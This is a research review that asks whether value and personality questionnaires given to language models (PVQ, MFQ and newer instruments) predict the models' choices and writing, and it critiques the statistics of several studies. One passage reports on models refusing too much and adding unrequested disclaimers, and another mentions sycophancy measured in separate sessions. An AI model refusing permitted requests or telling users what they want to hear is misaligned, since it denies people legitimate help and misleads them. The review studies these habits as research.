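Huang and colleagues compared models' PVQ scores with their choices between actions. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten actions per request, one for each of Schwartz's values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. In one, a separated parent complains that the father of their three-year-old is taking the boy to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle, and to remind the father of the family's traditions.

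A respondent's choice score for a value is the share of choices that went to actions written for that value, minus the 10% expected by chance. The correlation between the ten choice scores and the ten centred PVQ scores was 0.32 for the ten models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who took the PVQ and answered a sample of the scenarios. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and acting that models share with people.

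The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too small to interpret, because each correlation is calculated from only ten pairs of numbers, one for each value. With so few pairs, a single correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. Averaging over ten models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the models are so alike.

The models made almost identical choices. Every pair's choice scores correlated at 0.99 or above, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 people. This suggests that the choices depended mostly on which action was good advice. Proposing a meeting is a sensible reply to the parent, and someone who cares deeply about tradition could easily agree. If so, the weak correlation with the PVQ is due more to the options than to a failure to act on values. The PVQ also has little to predict, since the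 models' choices hardly differ.

It is also hard to tell which value an action expresses. When Huang and colleagues asked two experts to pick out the action written for a given value, the experts were right 91.3% of the time. But people who hold a value may not agree with a text that readers think expresses it. *Value Portrait* took texts from two datasets labelled by value and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. It then checked whether the people who agreed with a text held the value on its label, which was true for only 5% of the texts from one dataset and 10% from the other. The paper also had GPT-4o write replies aimed at particular values, and only 11.25% matched the intended value. The actions in the Reddit scenarios could have the same problem, which would weaken the correlation for both people and models.

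### Ordinary requests and free answers

*Value Portrait* handles this problem by using people's own values to decide what each item measures. Its researchers took 104 real requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each. They asked 681 people to rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and to fill in the 21-item PVQ. Each reply had about 46 raters. A reply became an item for security, for example, if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with how much they valued security.

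This is a better basis than an expert's label, but some of the links are probably accidental. The 520 replies and ten values gave 5,200 possible links, of which 549 passed the test in one direction or the other. With 46 raters, chance alone produces a strong enough correlation about 4% of the time, so up to about 220 of the 549 links could be false. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of these errors but doesn't eliminate it.

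When 44 models rated the same replies, most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. This differs from the usual PVQ profile mainly in security, which ranked near the top instead of the middle, and universalism, which was close to neutral instead of near the top. The broad outline of the PVQ profile therefore carries over to more realistic material, but the models were still giving ratings, and a model could rate a reply highly without ever writing anything like it.

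*STONIC* tests whether a model's ratings match its choices and its own writing. It uses 5,144 situations from four collections, including the *Value Portrait* requests, and 35 model configurations, 15 of them base models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

Ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' conditions for reporting the effect, including a consistent direction across the four collections. The link was weaker when the researchers converted the answers into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values, as the table shows. Its first three figures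 are medians, and the last covers only 14 configurations.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 0.04 |

The first three rows compare answers about the same situations, while PVQ items aren't about any particular situation, so the near-zero figure in the last row doesn't prove that the PVQ is worthless. A request from someone in danger calls for an answer about safety, whatever the model's general priorities. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight comparisons, and then wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control.

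The free-answer rankings also depend on the program that identifies values in the text. The main one found no value in 47% of the answers, while another found several in almost every answer. Three people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the programs' scores were closely related to the human correlations in *Value Portrait*, which again suggests that identifying a value in a text differs from holding that value.

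Models were much more consistent in preferring their own answers. When *STONIC* offered them a choice between their own earlier answer and a prewritten response, the typical model's preference for its own answer was equivalent to choosing it about nine times out of ten. This could reflect a stable view of the situation or just a preference for its own style and level of detail. Because the different kinds of evidence disagree, *STONIC* proposes that researchers report ratings, choices and free answers separately, treat missing answers as missing, and test two kinds of evidence on the same situations before claiming that one predicts the other.

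In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) replaced the ten cultural map questions with scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. For example, the question about religion became a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All three leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values when asked directly, and leaned further towards both in the scenarios, so the lean is not just a product of the survey format in these models.

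How far they moved is less informative. Dang and colleagues took the model's probability of choosing the secular or self-expressive option and rescaled it to the original answer scale. A model that gives the tolerant option a probability of 0.9 gets 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 on a ten-point scale, even if it would have rated the same subject 7. A mild but confident preference becomes an extreme score. Some scenarios also involve more than the value they are meant to test. A devout member of a minority faith might welcome elective holidays, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that law or company policy can determine the answer in legal and workplace settings.

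### Values supplied in the prompt

Researchers can also give a model a value or political identity and see whether its behaviour changes. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this with GPT-3's DaVinci2. In a dialogue, someone asked the model to donate to Save the Children. If the model agreed, it chose among sums from $10 to $250. For each moral foundation, the researchers used the instruction that had most raised DaVinci2's score on that foundation relative to the others. The table shows the average donation over 20 runs.

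| Purpose of the instruction | Instruction | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $92.66 |
| Conservative | "You are politically conservative." | $23.93 |
| Moderate | "You are politically moderate." | $79.36 |
| Liberal | "You are politically liberal." | $95.86 |
| Raise care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88.09 |
| Raise fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108.07 |
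| Raise loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $144.87 |
| Raise authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $97.71 |
| Raise purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112.45 |

The conservative model's figure is low because it refused to give anything in about seven runs out of ten. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that MFQ scores are related to behaviour on another task, so a consistent bias in the scores may indicate a bias in other tasks.

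Abdulhai and colleagues' results are weak evidence that MFQ scores predict donations, because the instructions changed both. Conservatives give loyalty and authority more weight than liberals do, yet the instructions that raised those two scores also raised donations, while telling the model to be conservative reduced them. With no instruction, DaVinci2's MFQ scores were closest to those of conservatives, but it gave almost as much as it did when told to be liberal. The wording of the instructions explains the donations better than the scores do. A model told that it would sacrifice itself for its country is being given a direct hint to be generous. The instruction to be conservative may have produced a caricature, since Abdulhai and colleagues cite evidence that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals do.

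Yehudai and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour. They told models to value one thing highly, and found that the resulting links between values and behaviour resembled human ones, including in the game about sharing money. Across seven models, the resemblance was 0.37 to 0.50 for which charitable causes to support, and 0.60 to 0.79 for how often a respondent does various everyday things. But nearly all of this "behaviour" consists of questionnaire answers. A model has no everyday life to report on, so its answers about everyday activities describe what a person with that value would probably do.

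Like the correlation between models' and people's PVQ profiles, this measure of resemblance is unaffected by the strength of the pattern, so a model could reproduce the human one while exaggerating how closely behaviour is tied to values. Suppose a value correlates with three behaviours at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 among people, and at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 among the simulated people. The resemblance is 1, yet the value accounts for 9% of the variation in the first behaviour among people and 81% among the simulated people.

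Telling a model to hold a value can also have unexpected effects on its answers to realistic material. In *Value Portrait*, telling GPT-4o to hold universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction raised its score for that value more than its score for any other. Telling it to hold benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 points but its security score by 1.08. Huang and colleagues found that four models correctly identified the action that best reflected a given value 88.7% of the time. The models chose the matching action somewhat less often when answering as a person who strongly held the value, and Gemini had the largest average drop, at 3.9%.

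Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance, but it could equally be good role-play. A person who values achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious option in every family dispute. The first task rewards the action that best illustrates a value, while the second is about what a person would do, so the answers should sometimes differ.

### Why a test that works for people can fail for models

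Psychologists validated these questionnaires on people, and that evidence may not apply to models, partly because models have probably seen the items before. The MFQ and PVQ are online, along with their scoring keys and many published results. Abdulhai and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-3 learned from completed MFQs, most of them by conservatives. A model that recognises an item could reproduce a typical answer unrelated to how it treats a user.

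In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models play each of 100 real employees and answer Lithuanian questionnaires about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. They also asked the models to recall questionnaire items, given either the item's number or the text of the previous item. No model reproduced more than 4.7% of the items nearly word for word, and 22 reproduced none. Recall was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled human ones (a correlation of −0.04).

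This is good evidence against memorised wording in that study, but Lithuanian translations of workplace questionnaires are far more obscure than the English MFQ. A model also doesn't need the exact wording to produce a liberal profile on request. Training on text that says liberals score high on care and low on purity is enough.

Another reason is that a model has no life for the phrase "like me" to refer to. Huang and colleagues used five versions of the PVQ instructions, which dealt with this problem differently. One asked how closely each statement matched the model's own "personality" or "inclinations", and another told it to answer "as if you were an individual reflecting on your current internal state". *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gave seven psychological instruments to nine models, says that a score may reflect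 uncertainty about whether a human item applies to a machine, as well as the aims of post-training, the framing of the prompt and refusals.

Scores may predict behaviour poorly even when the questionnaire asks about things models actually do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too much and adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five highly reliable scales. In the same study, 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' scores was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

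Correcting for noise in the human ratings left four of the five scales near zero and the fifth, verbosity, at 0.40, so the noise doesn't explain the result. Contreras measured habits of style and helpfulness, so his study doesn't directly test moral or cultural values. But it shows that replacing human items with suitable ones isn't enough, and that scores can be highly reliable yet have almost no validity.

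The same study also gives reason for caution about using one model to judge another's behaviour. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Part of the apparent agreement between a model's stated values and its conduct could therefore come from the judge and the tested model sharing a view of good behaviour.

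Models may also give answers because people approve of them. People do this too, but post-training explicitly rewards models for it. *Value Portrait* suggests that post-training may explain the high benevolence and low power scores it reports. The scores could still be accurate, since the same training shapes how a model treats its users. But they would differ from the model's behavior if training covered direct questions about values more thoroughly than the situations in which those values matter.

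Finally, the items may relate to one another differently in models than in people. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, 33% of the pairs of related scales overlapped so much among real employees that they failed a standard test of whether they measure different things. Among employees simulated by the models, the average was 67%. The models also used a narrower range of the answer scale than people did, despite explicit instructions to use all of it.

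To see what this does to predictions, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's simulated employees to fit a formula that predicts job performance from engagement and attitudes to change. They then applied it to real employees and computed

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A formula based on other real employees scored 0.28. The formulas based on simulated employees averaged −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average performance for everyone, although four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human-based formula. The model whose answers looked most human overall scored −0.24. Its resemblance to people (0.81, where 1 is perfect) was no better than that of a purely statistical generator that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had fitted to other employees' answers (0.82).

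These results show that believable answers and high internal consistency are poor evidence of validity. In 79% of model-scale combinations, internal consistency was higher than among people, because the answers varied too little. However, the models were imitating particular people on workplace questionnaires, so the results do not show that a model's default PVQ or MFQ score is invalid.

### Comparing models with people

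The best defence of the questionnaires is that critics hold models to a standard that people don't meet. People's PVQ scores correlate with their choices at 0.41, hardly better than the models' 0.32. Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people both the direct survey questions and the matching scenarios. Direct answers predicted scenario choices for only six of the ten questions, although a larger sample might have revealed weaker links for the rest. If a believer can reasonably vote for elective holidays, a model can do the same without contradicting its answer about religion.

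*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) directly supports this defence. When models answered a fine-grained questionnaire in the same session as the behavioural tasks, their self-reports matched their behaviour about as well as people's intentions match their behaviour in meta-analyses. The Big Five personality questionnaire did roughly ten times worse under the same conditions. Some of the failures in earlier research may therefore come from questionnaires that are too general. The MFQ and PVQ are general too, so it would be unfair to expect them to predict a specific act as well as a stated intention does.

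Questionnaire answers matched behaviour less closely when the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions. The match disappeared for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but hardly changed for honesty calibration and a test of implicit associations. Separate sessions are the more useful test because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply stay consistent with them, and because users rarely talk to a model that has just filled in a questionnaire. Whether a self-report predicts behaviour seems to depend on the behaviour, so a good result on one task doesn't show that self-reports will predict behaviour on others.

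Questionnaires are also less useful for models than for people, even when the correlations are equal. Psychologists rely on them partly because nobody can follow thousands of people through thousands of decisions, but researchers can test a model on that many. Huang and colleagues asked nine of their ten models all 15,000 of their scenario questions, each in five wordings. The models' choices varied less with the wording than their PVQ scores did (2.5% against 9.3%), although percentages from such different measures are only roughly comparable.
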